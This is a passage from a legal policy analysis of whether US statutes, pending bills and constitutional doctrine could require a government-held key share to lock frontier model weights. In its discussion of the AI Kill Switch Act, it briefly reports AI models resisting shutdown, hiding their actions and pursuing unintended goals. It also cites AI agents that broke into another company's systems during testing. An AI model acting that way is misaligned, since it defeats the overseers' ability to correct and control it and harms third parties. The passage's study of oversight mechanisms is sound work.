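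Warheads also spend nearly all their time in storage, whereas a model is useful only while it runs. For years the commission could hold bombs without depriving anyone, since nobody was using them. The generals still won the argument, mostly by saying that civilian custody could cause a few minutes' delay if war came. A run lock could interrupt useful work every day, so the pressure to loosen it would be greater and would start at once. Civilian custody is a better guide to a transfer lock, which requires the keyholder's approval only on the rare occasions when weights have to move. Even then, the armed forces would probably argue that they need their own copy close at hand, as they argued about warheads in the 1950s.

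If a government share did weaken, it might do so much as civilian custody of nuclear weapons did, with the regulator remaining its official holder. A regulator with few engineers could come to rely on the company's staff to run its vault. It might then appoint the company's head of security as its representative, as the commission did with ships' captains, or agree to consent automatically in any emergency the company declared.

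A statute could rule out some of this by forbidding the keyholder to delegate to anyone who works for the company or uses the model, and by requiring a new law, not just an order, before the government gave up its share. The 1946 Act had no such provisions. Truman and Eisenhower could order the transfers by writing to the commission, without a vote in Congress.

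## Whether current law or pending bills would authorise a required share

The US government would need three legal powers to impose a required share on an unwilling company. First, it would need the power to make the company encrypt its weights in a prescribed way and delete every unlocked copy. Second, it would need the power to obtain part of the key for an agency, which would keep that part for as long as the company uses the model. Third, it would need the power to forbid the company from running or moving the weights until the agency consents.

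When officials restrained AI companies in 2026, they relied on laws that Congress had passed for other purposes. The Institute for Law & AI calls such authorities "potentially legally questionable" and objects that the affected company gets no due process. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Office of Rep. Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

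### Five existing laws and three demands

| Law | Prescribe the encryption | Obtain a lasting share | Require consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Perhaps, for a model the government orders | No | Perhaps, for a time, if weights or chips count as scarce |
| Export Control Reform Act | As a condition of an export licence | Perhaps, as a condition of an export licence | Yes for exports and foreigners' access; no for Americans at home |
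| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Perhaps, against a foreign threat | Probably not | Yes, if the threat is foreign and a foreigner has an interest in the property |
| Atomic Energy Act | For nuclear secrets | No | Before anyone shares nuclear secrets |
| Invention Secrecy Act | No | No | Before anyone discloses an invention covered by a secrecy order |

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act of 1950 against Anthropic. Title I of the act lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders. This power makes a company supply something, whereas a required share is meant to restrain the company. An order might specify how the company encrypts the copy it delivers. But under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may turn down an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold for two years. A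 model that executives keep to themselves fits that exception well.

The same title lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, which comes closer to a consent requirement. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to stop companies from exporting certain masks and gloves without its approval. However, the president can control a material's distribution in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to national defence. Masks were scarce because hospitals used them up, but weights can be copied, so the finding would be hard to defend for them. It might be easier to defend for the chips that run them.

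The Defense Production Act can't give an agency a lasting key share. The original version let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Most of the remaining powers are temporary and were due to expire on 30 September 2026. A stopgap law extended the Act to 11 December, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the law was signed on 2 September.

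A House bill would extend the Act to 2031 but narrow it. Under the bill, the president could use Title I only to deal with a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but it had no Senate counterpart by mid-August.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is better suited to requiring consent, because it works mainly through licences that exporters must obtain beforehand. The Commerce Department can attach conditions to a licence, so it could let a company send weights to a foreign data centre only if they were encrypted and an agency held part of the key. Under the department's regulations, a company that needs permission to send controlled software abroad already needs permission to send a key that it knows would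 release that software.

The Act covers much less inside the United States. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as an export even in California, which is presumably how the June directive reached Anthropic's foreign employees. The Act also mentions "in-country transfers", but these are changes of user or purpose within a foreign country. An American executive who moves weights between two American data centres, or runs them with a team made up only of Americans, is not exporting them. Congress exempted most decisions under the Act from the ordinary rules for judicial review of agencies, so companies have unusually little recourse against them.

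The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis for most economic sanctions, has the broadest wording of the five. After declaring an emergency, a president may "direct and compel" or "prevent or prohibit" the use and transfer of property. But the threat has to come largely from abroad, and a foreign country or national must have an interest in the property. Both conditions are easier to meet when a foreign spy steals weights than when a chief executive misuses them at home. Government lawyers could cite a company's foreign investors to meet the second condition, but they would still need a foreign threat. The Act also exempts "informational materials", which helped TikTok defeat restrictions in court in 2020, and a company could argue that the exemption covers weights.

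The Supreme Court read this law narrowly in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), ruling 6–3 that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. An order forbidding a transfer has a stronger legal basis than a tariff, because the Act lists prohibition among the president's powers. Whether the Act authorises a permanent handover of part of a key is more doubtful, because its separate confiscation clause covers only the property of foreigners involved in hostilities or attacks against the United States. That clause would have little purpose if the general powers already allowed the president to take property permanently.

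Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about designing nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even if they have never worked for the government. In 1979, a federal judge relied on this law to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after others published similar material. If a model could produce working weapon designs, officials might argue that its weights contain such secrets and that the company must secure them to official standards. But the company could avoid this requirement by removing the model's knowledge of weapon design, and its leaders would still have the model's other capabilities.

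Finally, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets officials forbid an inventor to disclose what is in a patent application for up to a year, and they can renew the order. Companies treat weights as trade secrets and don't apply for patents on them, so officials have no application to act on. Even a valid order would require only secrecy, so it wouldn't stop executives from running a model in secret.

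### Presidential orders without clear authority from Congress

A president might instead try to impose a share by executive order, without a statute. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). When a strike threatened to stop steel production during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents were to keep running the mills on the government's behalf. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no power to do this, because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised his order.

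Later courts have mostly followed a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. He put Truman's seizure in the weakest category. Congress had provided other ways to deal with strikes, and in 1947 it had declined to give presidents a general power to seize plants. Two statutes, including the Defense Production Act, did allow some seizures, but the government admitted that it hadn't met their conditions.

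An executive order for a required share would probably fall into Jackson's uncertain category, because Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden one. A company could argue that the order belongs in the weakest category because Congress let the requisition power expire the year after *Youngstown*. The government could answer that letting a power expire is different from prohibiting its use. A president would have a stronger legal case for setting conditions on models that the military uses.

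If the president relied on one of the five statutes, a company could invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress for any power of great economic and political significance. A vague or rarely used clause isn't enough. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that such a clause in the Clean Air Act didn't empower the agency to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal. A court could well rule the same way on a veto over whether a frontier company can run its main product, and none of the five statutes mentions weights or decryption keys.

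How the doctrine applies in emergencies is less certain. In *Learning Resources*, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that emergency statutes are no exception to it, and he gave weight to the fact that no president had used the statute in that case for tariffs in half a century. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. The disagreement may not matter much for a key share, because on an ordinary reading these laws don't grant a power over keys either.

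Congress has been explicit when it wanted to control how companies build communications systems. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires telephone companies to design their networks so that investigators can carry out lawful wiretaps. It also bars law enforcement from dictating a specific design, and it requires companies to decrypt calls only if they supplied the encryption and can undo it. That same year, the government adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard. A court would probably expect similar detail in a law that made a company give up part of its key.

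### What a company could agree to

A company can consent to things that the government couldn't order. The simplest way to get that consent is through a procurement contract. An agency could refuse to buy a model unless the company locked every copy and gave part of the key to a different agency. The defence authorisation act for 2026 already requires the Defense Department to write security standards for the advanced AI it buys, and these could include such a condition. But the company's leaders might break the contract to gain sole use of the model, even though the government could then cancel it and sue for damages. A company that didn't need the business could also turn the contract down, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon's clause.

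Security agreements impose more requirements on how a company governs itself. When a defence contractor with foreign owners wants access to classified information, the Defense Department can require it to appoint department-approved outside directors and form a board committee on security. AI companies that want classified work might accept a keyholder on similar terms.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies led by the Treasury, can make comparable demands when a foreigner buys into an American company. Its powers come from a section of the Defense Production Act that does not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The committee can make its approval depend on a binding agreement, so in principle a foreign fund that wanted a large stake in an AI company might have to persuade the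 company to accept a required share. However, the agreement can address only risks that arise from the foreign investment, so it could not cover the risk from an American chief executive's ambitions, which would exist without the investment.

The best-known agreement of this kind gave the government a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel. President Biden blocked Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, from buying U.S. Steel in January 2025. President Trump allowed the purchase in June, after the companies had signed a national security agreement and promised the government the share. The share pays no dividends, but U.S. Steel's charter requires its holder's written consent before the company can take certain steps, including changing its name, moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, moving production or jobs abroad, cutting promised investment, and closing American plants before agreed dates.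 The charter gives the right of consent to Donald Trump by name while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce Departments afterwards.

The government used the share within three months. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that U.S. Steel had dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after Commerce Secretary Lutnick warned that Trump would block it. A veto over closing a plant is in effect a power to keep it running, so a list of vetoes can give the government some control over a company's operations. An AI company could avoid this by limiting the list to steps that increase the danger, such as moving weights to a new site. If the list included withdrawing a model from sale, the president could make the company keep selling it.

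A golden share can be enforced only through the law. A court could order U.S. Steel to move its headquarters back if it left without consent, but could not recall weights that a company had copied. A charter and a lock could support each other. Cryptography cannot stop a company from training a frontier model outside the lock, but the charter could forbid directors to do so. If the directors ignored the rest of the charter, the lock would keep the weights unreadable.

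Consent is also less voluntary than it looks when the government has something the company needs. Nippon Steel needed Trump's approval to complete a purchase worth about $14 billion. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 release at the government's request, and the Center for American Progress sees the later permission for a broad launch as "formalizing the practice of government approval". Agreements like these can introduce a required share sooner than Congress could. But they bind only the companies that sign, and an administration can negotiate the terms in private and later give them up in exchange for something else.

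### What the bills would authorise

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the main proposals to regulate frontier AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) counted 11 AI bills that had cleared committee by mid-September, none of which had reached the House floor. The table compares five proposals, ending with whether each would catch executives who misuse a model that obeys them.

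| Proposal | What the government could do | When | Executives misusing an obedient model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Order the company to slow or shut down a model | After certain incidents | Misses them |
| Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill | Demand weights and code, test the model | Before the company offers it to others | Misses them if they keep the model in-house |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Suspend training, release or internal use | When catastrophe is imminent | Catches only some mass-casualty or billion-dollar plots |
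| MONITOR Act | Refuse approval | Before release | Misses them if they release nothing |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Put evaluators inside companies, limit the growth of capabilities | Mostly 18 months after it becomes law | Evaluators might notice |

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026, would make large AI companies maintain a way to shut down their models. If the homeland security secretary determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, the secretary could order a company to use this capability, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C.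 Circuit within 60 days. A company that disobeyed could be penalised up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing.

This would not give the government a key. The company's staff would operate the switch, so an order would work only if they obeyed it. The maximum fine is severe for the smallest company the bill covers, which takes in $500 million a year from its model, or about $1.4 million a day. But a company taking in $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, could pay the fine and keep running, and a fine would not deter an executive who was close to seizing power.

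The incidents also do not cover a chief executive telling an obedient model to plan a coup. They include a model that resists shutdown, hides what it is doing or pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, but the obedient model would be pursuing the goal its operator intended. The secretary could act if the executive had interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the model down, but somebody would have to give that instruction first.

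In any case, the bill might not cover a model that insiders kept to themselves. It applies to a company that operates a covered system, offers "such technology" to outsiders and earns the required revenue from it. Read literally, this leaves out a secret model that earns nothing. Lieu and Moran cite the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems as a reason for the bill. The bill might not have covered that incident either, because the agents were in internal training and tests, and the bill excludes whatever happens in structured testing.

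The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would go further towards government control. It would set up a testing programme at the Energy Department and forbid companies to deploy an advanced model unless they took part. Companies that failed to hand over requested materials, which could include source code, training data and weights, would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to develop options for overseeing superintelligent AI, including nationalisation. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill of theirs.

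A government that received the weights this way would have its own copy, which it could run unless the law also required that copy to be locked. The company would gain no protection against the government. A required share is a more modest demand because it gives the government only a veto.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a workable set of rules for a veto. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, after months of negotiation with Representative Lori Trahan. It went to two House committees as H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the veto power in that version. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding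 and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it with a new finding. Each order would state what the company had to do to end it. The company could get a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

This version also addresses the keyholder's lack of information. The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The organisation would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Unlike today's embedded evaluators, it would have a legal right to see the developer's unredacted records at any time, although the developer would still choose and pay it.

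The definition of catastrophic risk is too narrow to cover most abuse by a company's leaders. It requires a material risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. Using a model to hack an army's computers might meet this test, but using one for political strategy or blackmail probably would not. The definition also excludes lawful federal activity, so the secretary could not apply this power to much of the government's own use of AI.

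One clause might block a required share because it makes these orders the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk. If the clause became law, an agency could not require a share on those grounds without an amendment. The agency could still try other grounds, such as the national security reasons given for the June directive.

Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) discusses the new version alongside Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

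Neither the MONITOR Act nor the SAFE AI Act, as Transformer describes them, involves a key share. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, which satisfies the demand for consent in that one situation. This resembles a transfer lock, but without a technical mechanism to enforce it. Officials would have a reason to examine a model for hidden loyalties before an army or another customer received it, but executives could use the model in-house in the meantime. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies, where they could see what a session request leaves out. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

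Regulators might try to achieve part of this arrangement through rules. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary require companies to have the technical means to stop a model, and the July FRONTIER Act would let an official set minimum requirements for plans that cover the security of weights. Either power might support a rule requiring companies to encrypt their weights and divide the key among their own staff. A rule requiring the government to hold part of the key would be much more open to a major questions challenge, because both bills describe in detail how the government may stop a model and neither mentions a key.

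### What a statute for a required share would have to specify

A statute that met all three demands would first have to define which models and copies it covered. These would need to include models the company never sells, checkpoints saved during training and the government's own copies. The statute could not take effect until suitable chips existed, which may take years for some designs. The difficult choices after that are who holds the share and how they may use it.

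The holder should be an office with a stated quorum, rather than one named man, as in the charter for U.S. Steel's golden share. The July FRONTIER Act gives few details about the office that would implement it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that one line in the definitions creates the under secretary who would write most of the rules. That line specifies only that the commerce secretary appoints this official. A statute for a share would need to settle how long members serve, how many must agree and whether the commission loses its authority if a court strikes down its protections. It should also ban delegation, which the 1946 Atomic Energy Act did not.

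A state could choose a more independent holder than Congress can. *Slaughter* concerns the president's power, so California, for example, could give a share to a regulator whom its governor can't dismiss. The revised federal proposals would allow stronger state laws of this kind. However, a state law could bind only companies that do business in that state, and Congress could override the law later.

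The grounds for refusal have to cover what people do with a model as well as what the model does. None of the five proposals clearly allows officials to stop a chief executive whose model is working as ordered. A statute could list specific acts, such as hiding a model from the regulator, training outside the lock, giving weights to an unapproved site, removing a customer's safeguards without a record, or using the model to commit listed federal crimes. To refuse, the agency should have to produce evidence of one of these acts. A narrow list seems safer than a broader ground for a power that is used every day, although it would miss schemes that nobody had thought to list. Congress can add an act once such a scheme appears.

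The statute also needs a deadline for refusals. If a model earned $10 million a day, as in the earlier example, a 45-day provisional order under the July FRONTIER Act could cost the company $450 million, and a 90-day final order another $900 million, unless a hearing or court ended them sooner. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would lose up to $70 million in the week before its request for reconsideration failed. It would then depend on the D.C. Circuit, which took 200 days to decide Anthropic's case. The five-day limit suggested earlier would make a judge decide quickly on incomplete evidence, so it would make sense to let the agency apply again when it had more.

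The law would also need to specify what happens if the government doesn't respond to a request for its share. Companies that notify the government of a large merger may go ahead if it takes no action within a waiting period, usually 30 days, whereas under the AI Kill Switch Act an unanswered petition fails. With a cryptographic lock, legally treating silence as consent isn't enough, because the weights stay encrypted until somebody supplies the missing share. The court could use its duplicate share in this case too. Silence should count as consent for routine sessions of a version that officials have already examined, so that an understaffed agency can't shut a company down by accident. It should count as refusal for moving weights to a new site, because a wrong transfer may be impossible to undo.

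Judicial review should cover approvals as well as refusals. A company that loses access to its model will go to court, but if a company and an agency are colluding, neither has a reason to challenge an approval. The statute could let an inspector general, or a lawyer appointed to argue against unusual requests, ask a judge to suspend an approval. For refusals, the July FRONTIER Act is a good starting point because it puts the burden of proof on the government. The statute should also keep a company's current approval in force while a judge considers whether a condition is improper.

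The records required by the existing bills mostly cover what the government stops. Both the AI Kill Switch Act and the July FRONTIER Act would require Congress to be notified of every order. To expose collusion, a statute would also have to require a signed record of each approval, including the program it covered and any conditions. It should require a record of outside contacts about pending requests too. Federal law already requires this in formal agency hearings, and in 1993 a federal appeals court held that the rule covers the president and White House staff. The same rule would make it riskier for a White House official to tell the keyholder how to treat a particular company. It would not cover an official's contacts with the company alone, so the company should have to report those.

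Finally, the power should expire unless Congress renews it. The president would then need Congress to pass a new law to keep the share. If the power had no expiry date, Congress could take the share back from an unwilling president only with two-thirds majorities in both chambers. Congress has reauthorised the Defense Production Act at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, so a power that needs renewal can last a long time. But the Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in late 2025.

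A lapse would be more serious for a required share than for a power to place orders. If the agency stopped contributing its share when its authority ended, the company would be locked out of its own model because Congress had missed a deadline. If the agency kept contributing, it would be exercising a veto without legal authority. The statute could prevent both by having the court supply the missing share for existing models until, say, six months after a lapse, while Congress decided whether to renew the law. Weights could not move to new sites during that time. If Congress still had not acted by the end of it, the company would receive the government's share.

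## Constitutional limits: property, speech and searches

Even if Congress passes a clear statute of this kind and picks a keyholder that the separation-of-powers cases allow, a company could argue that the law takes its property, restrains speech, authorises unreasonable searches or denies it a fair hearing. A company that wins its property claim usually gets money while the law stays in force, but a court can strike down a law that violates free speech.

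### When a regulation takes property

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. A regulation can count as a taking even if officials never seize anything.

Some rules are automatically takings, however small the owner's loss. *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982) concerned a New York law that made landlords let cable television companies attach equipment to their buildings. The Supreme Court held that any permanent physical occupation is a taking, even if it serves the public and is as small as the cable on Jean Loretto's roof, which was about half an inch thick. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) applied the same approach to movable goods. To keep prices up, federal officials had ordered raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year, and fined a family that refused. *Cedar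 Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) concerned a California rule that let union organisers enter farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The Court held that this was a taking too, although the organisers were not there permanently.

For most other regulations, courts use a balancing test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The city had refused to allow a tower of more than 50 storeys on top of Grand Central Terminal. The Court weighed the owner's economic loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected when it invested, and the character of the government's action. It decided that the city owed the owner no compensation, and owners usually lose under this test.

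*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) matters most for AI companies because it established that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency secret test data to get its pesticides approved, and the agency could later use or disclose the data. The law promised confidentiality from 1972 to 1978, so breaking that promise for data submitted in those years could be a taking. After 1978, Monsanto knew that the agency might use its data and submitted it anyway, so it had no claim for that data.

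### Is a key share more like a cable or a licence condition?

A company would compare the government's share to the cable in *Loretto*, since the share is also small, lasts as long as the model, and is something the company can't remove. It deprives the company of an owner's basic right to use its property without anyone else's permission. After *Horne*, the government can't easily answer that the company agreed to the share by going into business, because the Court ruled in that case that selling raisins is not a special benefit for which the government can demand part of the crop.

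The government would argue that it has taken nothing. In *Loretto*, *Horne* and *Cedar Point*, someone other than the owner got to use the owner's roof, raisins or land. Holding a required key share would not let the government use or read the weights. If the company and the government generate the key jointly as separate shares, the company doesn't hand over a number either. The company would also own the chips that enforce the lock, and the Court in *Loretto* left room for laws that require landlords to install their own equipment, such as smoke detectors.

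*Cedar Point* also helps the government, because it allows officials to demand access as a condition of certain permits and gives Monsanto's pesticides as an example. In *Horne*, the Court distinguished pesticides from raisins partly because pesticides are dangerous. A great deal therefore depends on how judges apply that distinction to frontier models.

The licence comparison seems stronger for a transfer lock on new models than on models that a company trained before the law passed. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, discusses a similar problem with a California law that requires AI companies to publish summaries of their training data. California can call this a condition of entering its market, but the law also covers services offered since 2022, and companies can't go back and opt out of those. The comparison is weaker still for a run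 lock on a model that a company uses only in-house, because there is no market entry or sale for the government to attach a condition to.

Hattingh knows of no case in which anyone has won an automatic takings claim over trade secrets. xAI is making such a claim against California's training data disclosure law. In March a federal judge refused to suspend the law, although he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports an appeal to the Ninth Circuit. A law requiring key shares should be easier to defend than a disclosure law, because a share reveals no secrets. A law that made companies hand over a copy of their weights or a complete key would be much harder to defend.

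Even if the share is a taking, the government may owe very little compensation, because the amount depends on what the owner loses, not on what the government gains. A New York commission set the normal payment for cable installations like Loretto's at one dollar. In *Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington* (2003), the Court assumed that a state had taken the interest on clients' money but held that the state owed them nothing, because the clients could not have earned any interest themselves. Nobody buys or sells single key shares, and a company whose requests are always approved has lost little, though it would have a much larger claim if the regulator refused one.

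### When a refusal idles a model worth billions

In the earlier example, a 200-day refusal cost a company $2 billion. If the model would have sold for only a year before a better one replaced it, the refusal destroyed about 55% of its commercial value. A court might instead compare the loss with the value of the whole company, which would make the loss seem smaller.

Owners have often received no compensation when regulation sharply reduced the value of their property. *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915) concerned a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking in one neighbourhood. A brickyard owner said the ban had cut the value of his land from $800,000 to $60,000, but he received no compensation. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. But land keeps its value while the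 owner waits, and a frontier model could be obsolete after 32 months, so a company could argue that a long delay is the same as a permanent ban for a model. The government could reply by citing *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), in which the Court said that owners of movable property should be aware that new regulation might make it worthless.

Two wartime cases about mines are the closest analogies to a refusal under a run lock. In 1942 the government ordered most gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could go to more useful work, and kept them closed for nearly three years. The Court decided in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that this was not a taking, because the government had never occupied or used the mines. In 1943 the government took possession of coal mines to prevent a strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) the Court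 required it to pay one owner for losses during that time. If an agency only withheld its share, that would resemble the gold mine closures. If it withheld the share until the company agreed to run the model for the government, that would be closer to the seizure of the coal mines.

A refusal based on a specific danger would therefore probably not require compensation, even if it cost billions. The government is more likely to owe compensation if the refusal lasts for most of a model's useful life or if the agency can't show that the model was dangerous.

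### Are weights speech?

The precedents come from challenges to the government's 1990s rules on encryption software, which required a licence to export it and treated posting it online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him, reasoning that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The ruling did not extend to object code, the version that only a machine reads. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the court ruled again, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor sought to post encryption programs on his website. The Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but held that judges must also consider what the code does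 when run.

Weights look more like object code. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, 2024) points out that nobody writes weights or can read them. Leading specialists needed months and a lot of computing power even to begin interpreting a medium-sized model. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) likewise describes weights as instructions for machines.

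Others disagree, and their arguments don't depend on anyone being able to read the weights. According to an essay on Lawfare, a legal affairs site that also published both of those articles, language models are themselves a form of "pure speech", so restrictions on them should face the most demanding review. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, focuses on what models produce. He argues that people have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that a company makes protected editorial choices when it selects training data and designs guardrails.

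Salib (2024) does not regard a model's answers as anybody's speech, but accepts that a law burdening a tool for speech gets some First Amendment review. The usual test, intermediate scrutiny, asks whether a rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restricts no more speech than that interest requires. Salib and colleagues think that limits on transferring dangerous weights would pass, but that a regulator would fail if it rejected every application unread or deliberately set impossible standards. By that reasoning, an agency that stopped answering requests would probably fail too.

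Conditions about what a model may say would be the easiest to challenge. Salib and colleagues expect courts to strike down any law that forbids AI systems to criticise the government. An agency couldn't avoid the problem by making the demand privately. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the NRA sue a New York financial regulator who had allegedly pressed insurers to drop it because of its views. A company that lost its session after criticising the administration could also cite the California retaliation ruling in Anthropic's favour.

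### Refusing permission to publish

Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, in which the government stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Under an influential opinion in the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, the government had to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm to stop newspapers from printing the papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Courts apply a less strict test to licensing systems that have the right procedures.

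The procedures come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland conceded that they would have approved it, but the Court overturned his conviction because the system gave censors too much power to delay. In one earlier case, the first court ruling had taken four months. Under *Freedman*, a censor must either approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed time. The censor must then prove its case, and the court must decide promptly. The Court pointed to a New York procedure for books that required a hearing within a day of the parties' filings and a decision within two days of the hearing.

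Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply these rules to approval regulation, under which developers would need a licence to release a model. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. Even if it protects both, they expect courts to uphold a licensing system that has clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and that requires the government to justify each refusal. They still advise lawmakers to assume strong protection, to avoid losing in court. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the analysis, calls it "a starting point for future work" (Mark 2025, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*).

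Vagle (2026) takes a similar position in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. He considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing regime for them to include First Amendment protections. Those protections make sense for a key share, because they would limit the agency's leverage just as the five-day deadline suggested earlier would.

If a company wants to publish its weights for anyone to download and the agency withholds its key share, *Freedman* would require the agency to go to court quickly and prove that publication would be dangerous.

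The previous section suggested treating an agency's silence as a refusal when a company asks to move weights to a new site. For publication, that rule would probably fail *Freedman*, because the agency could block a release indefinitely without going to court. A statute could instead send every unanswered publication request to the court that holds the duplicate share. The weights could stay locked for the few days the judge needed to decide, since *Freedman* allows a short restraint to preserve the status quo.

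The agency might not need all of these safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court let a city require permits for large events in parks without following *Freedman*, because the rules had nothing to do with what people said there. A refusal based on a model's ability to design weapons could be similarly neutral. Mark and Scher warn that safety tests mostly examine text, so a court might decide that they regulate content. The government would then have to show that its rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups without requiring proof of an imminent attack, and expect the government to have an easier case on help with biological weapons than on loss of control over AI. A court could find the risk of a chief executive seizing power even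 more speculative, unless the agency had evidence of a specific act.

Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating published weights. This matters less for the leading American companies that keep their weights private. But it makes a transfer lock's restriction on publication the part that a company could most easily challenge on speech grounds.

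### Refusing permission to run a model in-house

If the agency refuses a session in which employees would have used a model to write software, the speech claim is weak, because running a model inside a company sends nothing to the public. The company would have to argue that the model is a tool for expression, as a press is for a newspaper. That argument has some support in *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. However, the tax applied only to the press, whereas a run lock would cover every use of a frontier model, including uses unrelated to speech.

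The claim gets stronger if the same refusal shuts down a model that the public uses. Customers would lose a source of information, so Barthold's argument about the right to receive information would apply, and some of them might sue. At least one company besides Anthropic had an interest in the June directive. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that Fable and its outputs are informational materials. The agency could reduce this risk by approving public and in-house sessions separately, which would let it stop a secret project without cutting off public users.

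A run lock therefore probably doesn't need the full *Freedman* procedure for in-house sessions, but including it would still be prudent because the same share controls both kinds of use.

### Searches through logs and evaluators

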